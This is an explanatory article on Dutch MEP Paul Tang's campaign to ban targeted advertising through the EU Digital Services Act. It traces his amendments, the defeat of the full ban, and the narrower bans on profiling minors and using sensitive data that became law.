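# Paul Tang and the Digital Services Act: the attempt to ban targeted advertising and what became law

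## Paul Tang's role and the first call for a phased ban in 2020

The Digital Services Act (DSA), EU Regulation 2022/2065, sets duties for companies that carry or host other people's content online, with the heaviest on the largest platforms. Between 2020 and 2022, while the EU was preparing and negotiating the law, a group of members of the European Parliament tried to use it to ban advertising that relies on personal data about the viewer. Paul Tang, a Dutch Labour member, was prominent among them. The attempt at a full ban failed, but the law bars online platforms from targeting ads by profiling minors, or by using sensitive data such as health or religion to profile anyone. It also adds rules on manipulative design and on the systems that choose what users see.

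Tang trained as an economist and spent ten years at the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, the government's economic forecaster. He sat in the Dutch lower house from 2007 to 2010 and in the European Parliament, as part of the Social Democratic group, from July 2014 to July 2024. He worked mostly on tax and finance there, and came to deal with technology companies through that work. From December 2018 he was rapporteur, the member who leads a file for a committee, on a proposed EU tax on digital services. Parliament backed his report by a large majority, but national finance ministers blocked the tax in March 2019. A month later, Tang and a colleague in The Hague proposed a Dutch version. After the 2019 election he became a substitute member of the civil liberties committee, which gave him his first formal role in the DSA.

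### How an EU law is made

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which Parliament cannot do itself. Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then have to agree on one text. Within Parliament, one committee leads. Its rapporteur drafts a report, members table amendments, and other committees submit opinions, each with its own rapporteur. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who follow the proposal and negotiate compromises. The lead committee votes first, followed by the whole Parliament in plenary, where members can table amendments again.

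The last stage is the trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. Agence Europe's *European Parliament committee adopts Christel Schaldemose's draft report on DSA proposal* reports that the Council settled its position on the DSA on 25 November 2021, that the plenary vote was due in January 2022, after the committee vote, and that trilogue talks were to begin under the French presidency of the Council, which started that month.

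Before the Commission proposes a law, Parliament can ask it to do so. Such a request has political weight but no legal force. *How the Parliament stakes out its DSA position* (2020), by the digital rights network EDRi, pointed this out about the three resolutions that Parliament passed in October 2020. That year, Tang led a committee's opinion on a draft resolution, which is one step further removed from legislation.

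### Targeted and contextual advertising

Targeted advertising uses personal data to decide who sees an ad. In *European Parliament calls to ban micro-targeted ads*, the privacy researcher Olejnik gives examples of the traits used: sex, age, being in Brussels, and a liking for yoghurt. A dairy company could pay to reach Brussels residents in their thirties who have shown they like yoghurt, whatever page they are reading. Some of these ads are sold through real-time bidding, an automated auction in which companies receive data about a user and bid to show that user an ad.

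Contextual advertising matches ads to the page rather than to the individual. MLex's *Big Tech braces for new restrictions as EU lawmakers seek curbs* gives the example of a film review blog that carries ads for cinema tickets or a streaming service. The advertiser needs to know only that the reader opened a film blog.

The 2020 texts also use some narrower terms. Micro-targeted ads are aimed at narrowly defined groups. Behavioural ads are based on records of what people have done online. "Personalised" covers both of these and any other ads tailored to the person.

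Targeted advertising was already regulated. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a legal ground for any use of personal data. Consent is one such ground, and it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The older ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, as most tracking cookies do. EDRi wrote that the GDPR already prohibits the use of personal data for marketing without consent. This overstates the regulation, since companies may also try to rely on a "legitimate interest", but together the two laws usually did require consent for tracking across websites.

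An official at BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer associations, questioned whether the consent was real, telling MLex that a user cannot know the thousands of companies in a real-time auction: "How can you consent to that?" EDRi thought new rules would be less urgent if data protection authorities enforced the existing ones properly. So from the start, the case for a ban rested partly on a failure of enforcement, which a new law would not necessarily fix.

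### The phase-out wording in 2020

Calls for tougher law predate Tang's. In January 2020, Social Democrats on the economic affairs committee tabled an amendment to a report on competition policy, asking for legislation that "severely constrains" personalised and behavioural advertising. Costas Mavrides and Rovana Plumb both signed it, according to *13 Amendments of Costas MAVRIDES related to 2019/2131(INI)* and *7 Amendments of Rovana PLUMB related to 2019/2131(INI)* on Parltrack, a public database of what members of the Parliament table and sign.

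By the spring, several committees were working on what the coming DSA should contain. *Parliament's voice in shaping the future Internet regulation*, a member's own overview of the files (Kolaja, 2020), lists Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, as rapporteur for the internal market committee's report and Tang as rapporteur for the civil liberties committee's opinion on that report.

The draft of this opinion called on the Commission only to introduce a "limitation on micro-targeted advertisements", especially those aimed at vulnerable groups. On 27 May 2020 Tang tabled amendment 62, which replaced this with a "phase-out prohibition on personalised advertisements, starting with minors". Parltrack's *Activities of Paul TANG related to 2020/2018(INL)* lists it among fourteen amendments on the same file. A rapporteur normally writes the draft opinion, so Tang was probably strengthening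 his own text.

The amendment did more than replace "limitation" with "prohibition". It extended the text from micro-targeting to all personalised ads, and the ban would apply to children first and everybody else later. A phased ban gives advertisers time to move to contextual methods, but the amendment set no dates and did not describe the later phases.

Tang then proposed the phrase for two other reports. On 5 June he and Lara Wolters, a fellow Dutch Labour member, tabled it as amendment 162 to the legal affairs committee's report on the DSA. Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2019(INL)* and *3 Amendments of Lara WOLTERS related to 2020/2019(INL)* both list the amendment. On 24 June Tang tabled the phrase again as amendment 201 to the civil liberties committee's report on fundamental rights, according to Parltrack's *12 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2022(INI)*.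 The words "starting with minors" appeared in amendments to all three reports within four weeks, which looks like a deliberate campaign to get the same wording into whichever text Parliament passed.

The civil liberties committee's finished opinion, dated 16 July 2020, dropped both the "phase-out" and the prohibition on all personalised ads, and returned to the draft's word "limitation" in a stronger form. In paragraph 8, the committee asked for strict limits on targeted advertising that depends on collecting personal data, beginning with a ban on "cross-context" behavioural advertising, and without harm to small and medium-sized businesses. The opinion is available in French as the European Parliament's *Recommandations à la Commission concernant une législation sur les services numériques* (2020).

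Cross-context advertising uses what a person did on one site or app to pick ads on another. Banning it first would have affected data brokers and companies that auction ad space, but not a large platform that targeted ads using only people's activity on that platform. The committee kept Tang's idea of a starting point but changed it from minors to a technique. Minors remained only in the sentence about possible harm, though a ban protecting them was one of the two advertising bans that later became law.

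The committee also credited platforms with voluntary steps on transparency and user control, and noted that the ePrivacy Directive already made targeted ads without consent illegal. Together with the clause on small businesses, these points read like a negotiated compromise. The opinion does not show which group asked for what, so Tang's name on the cover is not enough to treat paragraph 8 as his own preference.

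### What Parliament asked for in October

On 20 October 2020 the plenary voted on all three reports. The European Parliament's press release from that night, *Digital*, gives the figures.

| Committee and rapporteur | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request on targeted ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal market, Alex Agius Saliba | 571 | 26 | 94 | Stricter rules, in favour of less intrusive ads |
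| Legal affairs, Tiemo Wölken | 637 | 26 | 28 | Assess options, including a phase-out leading to a ban |
| Civil liberties, Kris Peeters | 566 | 45 | 80 | Concern about micro-targeting that plays on people's vulnerabilities |

The opinion that Tang led went to Agius Saliba's committee, whose resolution contained no phase-out. The phase-out appeared in the legal affairs resolution, whose rapporteur was Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat. In it, Parliament invited the Commission to "assess options" for regulating targeted advertising, including "a phase-out leading ...". The wording was already in a proposed compromise a week before the committee vote, according to ESP Coalition's *Behavorial ads may be 'phased out' under EU Parliament's report*, a copy of an MLex news story.

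Amendment 162 would have had the DSA contain a ban, while the resolution asked the Commission to consider one and no longer started with minors. The two texts are still clearly similar, and the amendment from Tang and Wolters was likely among the materials for the compromise. It is harder to say how much it contributed, because Parltrack lists 615 amendments on the legal affairs file and Wölken had to find wording that several groups could accept.

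A smaller edit by Tang and Wolters is easier to trace. The legal affairs draft favoured advertising that does not require "extensive" tracking of how users interact with content. Their amendment 160 changed "extensive" to "any", the word used in Parltrack's summary of the adopted resolution. EDRi's quotation from Agius Saliba's report still has "extensive". On paper, the amendment changed a preference for advertising without extensive tracking into a preference for advertising with no such tracking at all. Other members may have asked for the same change.

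The 637 votes were for Wölken's whole resolution, most of which concerned content moderation and users' contractual rights, so they do not measure support for a ban.

This nuance was soon lost outside Parliament. The European Publishers Council, whose members sell advertising next to news, wrote in *Right to quality journalism on publishers site funded by advertising* (2020) that the report called for personalised ads to be phased out and eventually prohibited, and described Wölken's approach as blunt. Parliament had used firmer language in another 2020 vote, quoted by Olejnik, which called on the Commission "to ban platforms from displaying micro-targeted advertisements". But in the resolutions written specifically for the DSA, the majority would support only an assessment.

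### The Commission's proposal and Tang's place in the negotiations

The Commission's proposal, published in December 2020, contained no ban on targeted advertising, phased or otherwise. It relied on disclosure instead. Online platforms would have to tell users that they were looking at an ad, on whose behalf it appeared, and which main parameters had led to them seeing it. Recital 52, part of the explanatory preamble, added that users should get a meaningful explanation of the logic used, including when it involved profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive would continue to govern whether platforms could use the data at all.

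The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU institutions on privacy, thought this too little. In its recommendation on the proposal, described in Eurasia Review's *EU Data Watchdog Wants Digital Services Act To Prohibit Targeted Advertising*, it urged Parliament and Council to go beyond transparency and consider "a phase-out leading to a prohibition" of targeted ads that depend on pervasive tracking. Wölken's resolution had used the same words, but supporters of a ban could now cite an independent regulator, which carried more weight than a non-binding vote.

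Tang's formal position was weaker in this second round than in the first. Parliament's papers do not name him as a negotiator on the DSA, although some accounts of his career call him the only Dutch one. In its draft report of 28 May 2021, the European Parliament (2021) lists Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, as rapporteur. It lists Henna Virkkunen, Geoffroy Didier and Patrick Breyer as rapporteurs for the opinions of the industry, legal affairs and civil liberties committees, respectively. Breyer, a German Pirate who sat with the Greens, therefore had the civil liberties post that Tang had held for the 2020 opinion. The civil liberties opinion that the European Parliament (2021) later published is also in Breyer's name.

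Tang did not lead the economic affairs committee's work on the act either, although he specialised in tax and finance. Parltrack's *Activities of José GUSMÃO related to 2020/0361(COD)* gives Mikuláš Peksa as author of that committee's opinion, and Parltrack's *Activities of Alfred SANT related to 2020/0361(COD)* credits Sant, another Social Democrat, with a shadow role on an opinion. Parltrack's *99 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/0361(COD)* lists only amendments. He may well have bargained informally within his group, which such records rarely show, but "negotiator" in Brussels usually means a rapporteur or a shadow, and the documents show him as neither.

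Tang's 99 amendments went to the civil liberties, economic affairs and internal market committees, and he shared at least some of them with other members. Parltrack's *Activities of Martin SCHIRDEWAN related to 2020/0361(COD)* lists Schirdewan, a shadow rapporteur on the lead report for the Left group, under the same internal market amendment 192 as Tang. The amendment was a new recital that would have allowed only contextual advertising. Without a negotiating post, Tang had to work through amendments like this one and through the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, the alliance of politicians, campaigners and companies that he initiated.

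## The proposed full ban: its wording, the arguments and the defeat

In 2021 Tang signed six amendments that would have added a complete ban on targeted advertising to the DSA. Parltrack lists them under four committees. Two are identical and the other four differ in wording, so several people probably helped write them. Breyer's draft opinion for the civil liberties committee had already proposed a ban, according to *Draft DSA IMCO & LIBE Reports* (2021), a response from IAB Europe, the trade association for online advertising.

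### What the amendments prohibited

| Committee and amendment | Providers covered | Prohibition | Context they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties 295 | Information society services | Collecting or processing personal data to determine who sees an ad | Keywords, device language, geographical region |
| Civil liberties 430 and economic affairs 381 | Intermediary services | Collecting or processing personal data to show digital ads | Keywords, device language, the ad's "digital location" |
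| Legal affairs 581 | Intermediary services | Collecting or processing personal data to show ads to a specific person or group | Keywords, language, approximate location |
| Internal market 746 | Information society services | Showing any ad that is not based on context | Keywords, language, approximate region |
| Internal market 1019 | Intermediary services | Collecting or using personal data to target or tailor ads | No list |

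None of the six amendments makes an exception for users who consent to tracking. They also dropped the phased approach of 2020, so the ban would have covered adults and minors at once.

Amendment 746 permits only contextual ads, so it also excludes targeting with non-personal data. Under Amendment 1019, a provider that legitimately learns something from which it can infer a user's physical, economic or social characteristics may not use that inference for advertising.

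Every version except amendment 1019 adds that the context must not identify a person, either directly or in combination with other information. Without this condition, a provider could combine a village, a rare language setting and an unusual search term, call all of it context, and reach a single household. In all of these versions except amendment 295, the condition also protects groups. The protection for groups is hard to apply because contextual ads usually reach a recognisable group. Read literally, amendment 581 might stop a pharmacy from advertising on a forum for people with diabetes, which its drafters probably did not intend.

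The amendments also differed in which providers they covered. "Information society services" include almost any commercial website or app. "Intermediary services" carry or host other people's content, so a newspaper that publishes its own articles would mostly fall outside that term. Amendments 295 and 746 would therefore have applied directly to news sites, while the other four would have reached them mainly through any intermediaries that handled their ads.

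### How the wording would apply

One example comes from Amendment 465, a recital, which says that the ban should not hinder a car ad on a website about cars. The other three readings below are interpretation.

A bakery in Ghent might want to show ads to people in and around the city. Amendments 295, 581 and 746 allow this. Amendments 430 and 381 mention only the "digital location" of the ad, which seems to mean the page or app. Their list of permitted context is open-ended, though, so a court could read it to include regions. Amendment 1019 has no such list. If the provider worked out the region from an IP address, which often counts as personal data, the ad might be illegal.

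No version of the proposed ban would have allowed retargeting after a shop visit. For example, someone looks at a pair of shoes in a web shop and sees an ad for the same pair on a weather site the next day. To show that ad, a company has to recognise the browser or the person on both sites.

Some versions of the ban would have ended limits on how often a person sees the same ad, a practice few people would call surveillance. If an advertiser wants nobody to see its ad more than three times a day, someone has to count how often each person has seen it. Amendment 746 rules this out most clearly, because it forbids storing data related to the ad. Amendment 295 probably does too, since the count determines who sees the ad next. Amendment 1019 is more likely to allow it, because counting views is arguably neither targeting nor tailoring.

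### Tang's argument and the industry's reply

In his December 2020 article *Biting through*, Tang responded to the Commission's new proposals and explained why he thought disclosure was not enough.

He first argued that personal data lets large platforms influence users' behaviour. The platforms decide which search results and posts people see and hold their attention for as long as possible, which gives fake news and hate speech a chance to spread. *A Guide to EU Legislators’ Push to Ban Microtargeted Advertising* (Cross-Kovoor, 2021) reports a related argument from Breyer. He said that online behaviour can reveal someone's sexual orientation or psychological problems, and he did not think individuals could judge the political consequences of giving such data away. In a later statement, IAB Europe (2022) called it a "mistaken belief" that targeted advertising causes disinformation.

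Tang's argument has a gap, because platforms also use personal data to rank posts, and an advertising ban would not have stopped that. The ban would still have left platforms with an incentive to hold people's attention, since a platform that sells contextual ads earns more when people stay longer.

IAB Europe's main legal objection was that the GDPR already governed data-driven ads. The GDPR offers six legal grounds for using personal data and ranks none above the others, so the association thought it wrong for the DSA to prescribe one ground, or exclude them all, for advertising alone. This describes the existing law accurately, but it does not rule out a stricter later law. Amnesty International's *Tracking-based advertising* (2022) replied that the harms go beyond data protection, citing studies in which Facebook's system may have kept job ads from women and older people.

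Tang also wrote that advertising brought in 99% of Facebook's turnover and 86% of Google's, and that the two companies together had half of all online advertising. Newspapers, he argued, lost income because they no longer had the exclusive right to show ads to their own readers. Once a tracker has recognised a newspaper's reader, an advertiser can reach the same person more cheaply elsewhere. Amendment 461, another recital, accordingly says that a ban would increase competition.

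IAB Europe, however, predicted that under a ban only a few companies with many services of their own could still infer people's interests from their behaviour, and that advertisers would move their money to those companies. That is a fair objection to a ban on tracking between sites, which the civil liberties committee had asked for in 2020, but it does not apply to the 2021 amendments, which would also have stopped Google from using someone's YouTube history to choose ads on YouTube. Google could still have sold most of its search ads, because a search term counts as context. Facebook relies much more on profiles and would probably have lost more.

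Small advertisers might have lost too. Daniel Knapp, IAB Europe's chief economist, argued that small firms depend on targeting because they cannot afford to waste money on people who will never buy. Some evidence supports this. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* summarises an experiment in which Facebook's parent company delivered ads without data from outside its own services. Costs rose, mainly for small advertisers.

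Tang was largely right about transparency, because disclosure alone would have left what he called the "revenue model of data hoarding" in place. IAB Europe thought information was enough, because consumers could then choose for themselves. It cited its own survey, in which 75% of Europeans preferred today's web to one without targeted ads. But in the survey's alternative, people would have had to pay for most sites and apps. Tang was proposing free sites with contextual ads, which was not one of the options.

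### Whether contextual ads can pay

In 2020 the European Publishers Council warned that a ban could damage news media that depend on advertising income. Tang answered that studies show non-personalised ads to be "much more effective and efficient", and called Ster, which sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, a textbook example.

Ster began its experiment out of necessity. In 2018 NPO started asking visitors clearly whether they accepted advertising cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a browser. Only one in ten did. Tom van Bentheim, who managed Ster's online team, writes that Ster lost 90% of its online ad space as a result. Within days a developer had built a way to show ads without personal data. Ster offered these ads at half the usual price, sold out of video ads within two months, and then raised the price to 75% of the old level. The one-in-ten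 figure is also relevant to the dispute about the GDPR, because it suggests that much of the consent other sites collected depended on how they asked.

Ster's *A future without advertising cookies?* describes its comparison of the two methods in the second half of 2019. Ster split display campaigns for four brands, showing half of each to visitors who had accepted cookies and half to visitors who had refused. The two groups clicked about equally often, and visitors without cookies were at least as likely to go on to buy or apply. In video campaigns, visitors without cookies watched to the end more often, while those with cookies clicked more.

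A weakness of this test is that visitors chose whether to accept cookies. People who refuse them may differ from people who accept them in age, income or interest in advertising, and any such difference could hide an effect of the cookies. The test also measured results for advertisers, not the publisher's income.

Ster stopped using advertising cookies altogether on 1 January 2020. Its revenue was 61% higher that January than a year earlier, and 76% higher in February, according to Brave's *New data shows publisher revenue impact of cutting 3rd party trackers*. Brave makes a browser that blocks trackers, so it had an interest in the result. Ster reported online turnover 50% above the first quarter of 2019. Amnesty International claimed a much larger rise of 149% for NPO in a paper written for members of the Parliament.

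The growth was real, but the comparison overstates the benefit of contextual advertising. In 2019 nine in ten visitors were already refusing cookies and Ster was still building its new system, so the 2020 results do not show what Ster would have earned with cookies on all its pages. Ster had also cut out intermediaries that used to take a share of advertisers' budgets. Its ad space was scarce too, because it could place one display ad per page, on only twenty of more than five hundred NPO sites.

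Cross-Kovoor doubted that less established publishers could copy a national broadcaster. Brave's *Update (Six Months of Data)* reports, however, that NPO's small sites did as well as its large ones. The number of ads sold rose by 88% on Powned.tv, a minor site, and by 86% on NPO's main news site. But Ster sold the space for both, so even the small site had the backing of a national sales house. The experiment was also short, as Ster gave up most online advertising from 2021 at the ministry's request.

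Randomised experiments avoid the problem of visitors sorting themselves into groups, and the newest large one produced evidence against Tang's position. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, by Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, analysed over 200 million ad views on more than 5,000 publishers' sites. It used a test in which Google randomly assigned Chrome users to keep third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the site being visited, lose them, or get Google's replacement, Privacy Sandbox. Removing the cookies cut publishers' ad revenue by about 35%, and by about 66% in the EU, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. Privacy Sandbox recovered only about 4% of the loss. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the work, but the UK competition authority, which oversaw the test, reached a similar figure. It found that revenue per ad view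 was around 30% lower without these cookies, even with Privacy Sandbox available, according to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*.

Older results vary widely. A 2019 study by Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, reported by MediaPost, found that cookies added only 4% to revenue, but it covered one media company during one week of 2016. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) reports that other industry experiments found price differences of 21% to 70%.

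None of these numbers estimates the cost of a ban. When some users lose cookies and others keep them, advertisers can move their money to the users they can still track, which exaggerates the loss. Kircher and colleagues looked for this shift after Apple blocked third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers in September 2020. They sampled 100,000 ad views a month from US websites and compared iPhones with Android phones. Revenue per view fell on iPhones and then recovered. It rose for a time on desktop computers, where tracking mostly continued.

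The recovery seems to have come from new ways of tracking people, which Tang's amendments would also have prohibited, so it supports his case less than it appears to. Kircher and colleagues contrast Apple's block with rules that leave no other tracking methods or users to turn to. After YouTube stopped targeting ads at children, for instance, creators made considerably fewer children's videos. A full ban resembles the YouTube case more than Apple's, although advertisers who want to reach adults online would still have to spend their money somewhere.

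Ster's experience shows that a well-known publisher with good technology and little ad space to sell can do well without personal data. It does not support Tang's claim that ads without it are generally more effective. A full ban would probably have reduced many publishers' income, at least at first. Nobody has measured by how much, because no market has imposed such a ban on everyone at once.

### The Coalition

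Tang was one of 19 members of the Parliament who founded the Tracking-free Ads Coalition in late January 2021. Tang's *Broad support for strictly regulating tracking ads* lists their political groups as the Social Democrats, the liberal Renew Europe, the Greens and The Left. More than 25 organisations, including EDRi, then joined as supporters. By September the Coalition had 20 members of the Parliament and 44 organisations, according to BEUC (2021). That autumn the Coalition asked Europe's 100 largest advertisers in a letter to stop using personal data in their campaigns.

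The members had pledged to "strictly regulate" the use of personal data for advertising, which is less than a ban. The looser wording may have helped bring four groups together, and it also left them room to accept something short of a ban.

The Coalition had no members from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group. Its members came from four groups, which together held 358 of the 705 seats in January 2022, just over half, going by the group sizes in HowTheyVote.eu's *Digital Services Act*. If the other groups opposed a ban, it would have needed the support of nearly every member of these four, and only about 20 of them had joined the Coalition.

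### How the ban fell

The civil liberties committee gave up the full ban in July 2021. Its opinion called for a ban on personalised ads aimed at children, on personalised political and other non-commercial messages, and on the use of sensitive data. Other commercial ads could still use personal data if people had freely opted in. Schaldemose also favoured an opt-in.

On 14 December 2021 the internal market committee adopted her report by 36 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions. In *Digital Services Act*, Cunningham describes restrictions on targeting minors and clearer choices for everyone else, but no general ban. In Alexandra Geese's *Digital Services Act* (2021), the Greens blamed a centre-right majority for the parts of the report they disliked. In early January Amnesty International told members that the committee's text on advertising fell "far short" and urged them to back stricter wording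 in plenary.

Campaigners also blamed lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Corporate lobbying undermined the EU’s push to ban surveillance ads* (2022) concluded that pressure from large technology companies had helped persuade lawmakers to abandon their original call for a phase-out and ban. People vs Big Tech, a campaign network, called the lobbying unprecedented.

IAB Europe wrote in June 2021 that it had "engaged extensively" with EU policymakers over the previous months, but such contact does not show what changed the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory's account overstates how far Parliament had gone at the start, since Parliament's 2020 DSA resolutions had asked only for an assessment. The potential majority was so narrow that the ban could have failed without any lobbying. Campaigners for the ban also lobbied, though presumably with much less money.

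The plenary voted on amendments late on 19 January 2022. Members did not adopt an outright ban, which Meyer (2022) calls a "far-left amendment" in *European lawmakers vote to ban online advertising based on sensitive information*, without giving a vote count. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU lawmakers reach agreement on Digital Services Act* instead credits the Coalition with the most significant advertising amendment, and says the Coalition accepted a compromise on minors after its bid for a total ban failed. The two accounts are consistent if most of the Coalition had already accepted less than a full ban and The Left put the full ban to a vote anyway.

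Members voted by a large majority for narrower bans on using sensitive data and on targeting minors, and also backed limits on dark patterns in consent requests.

A rule against tracking walls passed much more narrowly, by 329 votes to 303, with 60 abstentions. A tracking wall makes people accept tracking before they can use a service. The amendment required platforms to give people who refused tracking other "fair and reasonable" ways to use the service. For ordinary commercial ads aimed at adults, this was the closest the plenary came to Tang's original aim. If visitors to other sites had behaved like NPO's, most would have refused tracking, and targeted advertising would have shrunk without a ban. IAB Europe warned of a "free rider" problem, in which people use a service without accepting the advertising that pays for it.

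On 20 January Parliament adopted its whole negotiating position by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions. Among the Social Democrats, 139 voted in favour, one abstained and five did not vote, so Tang very probably supported it. The People's Party cast 142 votes in favour and none against. Its negotiator, Arba Kokalari, told The Parliament Magazine (*European Parliament adopts position on Digital Services Act*) that the compromise reflected her priorities "quite well". Of The Left's 39 members, 30 abstained. The same day IAB Europe asked the trilogue negotiators to reconsider the new advertising rules.

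## The bans that became law: profiling minors and using sensitive data

Parliament entered the trilogue with bans on targeting minors and on using sensitive data, and with its rule against tracking walls. Both bans became law in a narrower form than Parliament had voted for, but the final text left out the rule against tracking walls.

### The trilogue

According to Vermeulen (2022) in *The Digital Services Act*, Parliament insisted on the two bans, while the Council was generally reluctant to go beyond the GDPR. Negotiators first agreed on both bans in late March 2022, the news service Table.Media reported, during talks on a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" companies. They confirmed the bans for the DSA at the fourth trilogue on 31 March.

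The agreement was only "in principle", according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 4 April 2022* (2022). *Highlights from the Past Week*, from the German internet industry association eco, adds that the negotiators left the wording to technical talks and that Parliament's side was to draft a proposal. A few days later, members were working on a text that extended the ban on targeting minors from platforms with more than 45 million EU users to all online platforms. The text also tied the ban on using sensitive data to the GDPR's definition of such data. The French presidency had recently proposed something similar, according to IAPP's *European Parliament working toward new DSA compromise* (2022).

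The two sides were therefore close on scope by early April, but not on the details. Schaldemose told the internal market committee that Parliament was still waiting for the Council to move, as Agence Europe reported in *Christel Schaldemose leaves door open to European Parliament/EU Council agreement*. Targeted advertising was still unresolved on 22 April, the last day of talks. The negotiators reached a deal that night, after 16 hours.

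Parliament gave up part of its wording. Its January text prohibited targeting techniques that "process, reveal or infer" minors' personal data, or anyone's sensitive data, in order to display ads (quoted in Duivenvoorde and Goanta, 2023, *The regulation of digital advertising under the DSA*). The final text covers only ads based on profiling, and it protects minors only when the platform is reasonably sure they are minors. The restriction to online platforms probably predated the trilogue, because Parliament had put its bans in Article 24, which already dealt with advertising on platforms in the Commission's draft.

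The rule on tracking walls would have affected many more people. Platforms would have had to offer alternatives to people who refused tracking, and the law firm Reed Smith explains in *How does the January 2022 draft of the Digital Services Act affect adtech?* that these could include access with tracking-free ads. The final Article 26 has no such rule, so whether a platform may make tracking a condition of access still depends on data protection law. Reed Smith noted that national authorities disagreed about this. The narrow vote for the rule in January cannot have helped Parliament's negotiators defend it.

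The Pirate members also failed to win a "do not track" right, which would have let people refuse tracking on every site with a single choice in their browser. Marcel Kolaja blamed the national governments for this in Patrick Breyer's *EU Digital Services Act*.

### What the two articles prohibit

In the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2022), Article 26(3) bans online platforms from showing users ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data. Article 28(2) bans them from showing ads based on profiling that uses a user's personal data when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor.

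Both bans apply even with consent, which makes the DSA stricter than the GDPR, as Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *The EU Digital Services Act*. Under the GDPR, adults can explicitly agree to the use of their sensitive data, and parents can consent on behalf of a child below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16.

An online platform stores what its users supply and, at their request, shares it with the public. Facebook, TikTok and eBay are online platforms, but a news site that publishes its own articles is not. Both bans exempt companies with fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover or assets, unless their platform is very large. The DSA treats search engines as a separate category, so ads in search results may fall outside the bans.

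A message counts as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a shoe brand pays a video blogger directly to praise its trainers, the video does not count, even if the platform then recommends it to teenagers based on their profiles. Duivenvoorde and Goanta point out that this changes when the money passes through the platform, as in TikTok's Branded Missions, where brands pay TikTok and TikTok pays the influencers.

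Targeting counts as profiling only if it evaluates something about a person. According to Duivenvoorde and Goanta, an advertiser that selects users by the age and gender they entered themselves is not profiling them. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of Alice, a 12-year-old who writes on her social network page that she likes horses. Read literally, the law still allows the platform to show her ads about horses. In its press release on the deal, the European Parliament wrote of "fully banning targeted advertising" on platforms accessible to minors, but Article 28(2) does not go that far.

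The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal that person's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that a record of someone's visits to websites or apps can be sensitive if those sites or apps relate to a topic such as health or religion. This applies whether or not the company is looking for that information, and whether or not the information is correct.

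The scope of Article 26(3) also depends on what "using" means. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a social network that records someone's frequent visits to a page of kosher recipes, then lets advertisers reach people interested in "recipes". This is legal on a narrow reading, because the advertiser did not select anyone by religion, but illegal on a broad one, because the profile contains data suggesting that the person is Jewish. They prefer the broad reading, and recital 69 supports it. The recital describes the ban as "including" the use of profiling categories based on sensitive data, and that word would be pointless if the ban covered nothing else.

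The DSA does not define "minor", but the usual meaning in the EU is anyone under 18. It also does not explain when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. Under Article 28(3), platforms need not process additional personal data to find out, because a duty to check everybody's age would make them collect more data about everybody. As a result, the ban has little effect on a platform that knows little about its users' ages. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius hoped that Commission guidelines would clarify the point, but Article 28(4) provides for guidelines only on platforms' general duty to protect minors. The guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, available on EUR-Lex, restate the advertising ban and the rule on additional data.

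### Four cases

The table compares the DSA with the full ban that Tang and others proposed in 2021. It covers only platforms too large to be exempt.

| Ad | DSA | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| On a video platform, aimed at a 15-year-old by viewing history | Forbidden if the platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor | Forbidden |
| On a social network, aimed at people inferred to be ill | Forbidden | Forbidden |
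| The same ad on a news site, served by an ad network | Disputed | Forbidden |
| On an online marketplace, aimed at an adult by shopping history | Usually allowed with consent | Forbidden |

Suppose a 15-year-old has watched football clips for months and a platform has profiled him as a likely buyer of boots. If he gave his real date of birth when he signed up, the law bars the platform from using this profile to show him an ad. If he claimed to be 19, the platform may not know he is a minor, in which case the ban does not apply. The proposed full ban would have protected him in both situations without anyone having to establish his age, which is a practical argument for it. Both the full ban and the adopted law would allow an ad for boots beside a football video, as long as everyone who watches the video can get the ad.

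A social network that infers from someone's reading that they have diabetes, and sells access to them on that basis, is clearly profiling with health data. The ban has a gap if the user has simply entered "diabetes" in a profile. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss a similar example, in which a man declares that he is gay. They conclude that a company using his statement has arguably not evaluated anything, and so has not profiled him. The GDPR would still require explicit consent. The full ban would have covered both inferred and declared data.

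When the same ad appears on a news site, the site is not an online platform, but the ad network, which places ads on many different websites, may be one. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the network stores ads for advertisers, which the Court of Justice treated as hosting in a 2010 case about Google's AdWords, and that it spreads them to the public. The DSA's definition of an online interface includes "a part" of a website, so the ad space could be the network's own interface. They admit that this may seem counterintuitive, and only tentatively conclude that viewers are users of the ad network, but they note that two authors who took the opposite view gave no arguments for it. The full ban would have left less doubt, since some versions covered news sites directly.

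The difference is largest in the fourth case. Someone buys running shoes on a marketplace and then sees ads there for running socks. The DSA permits this, although the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive generally require consent. But suppose the person has also ordered medicine. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a shop which registers such an order is processing health data, so on the broad reading of "using", the marketplace would have to keep that order out of the advertising profile.

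### Reactions to the deal

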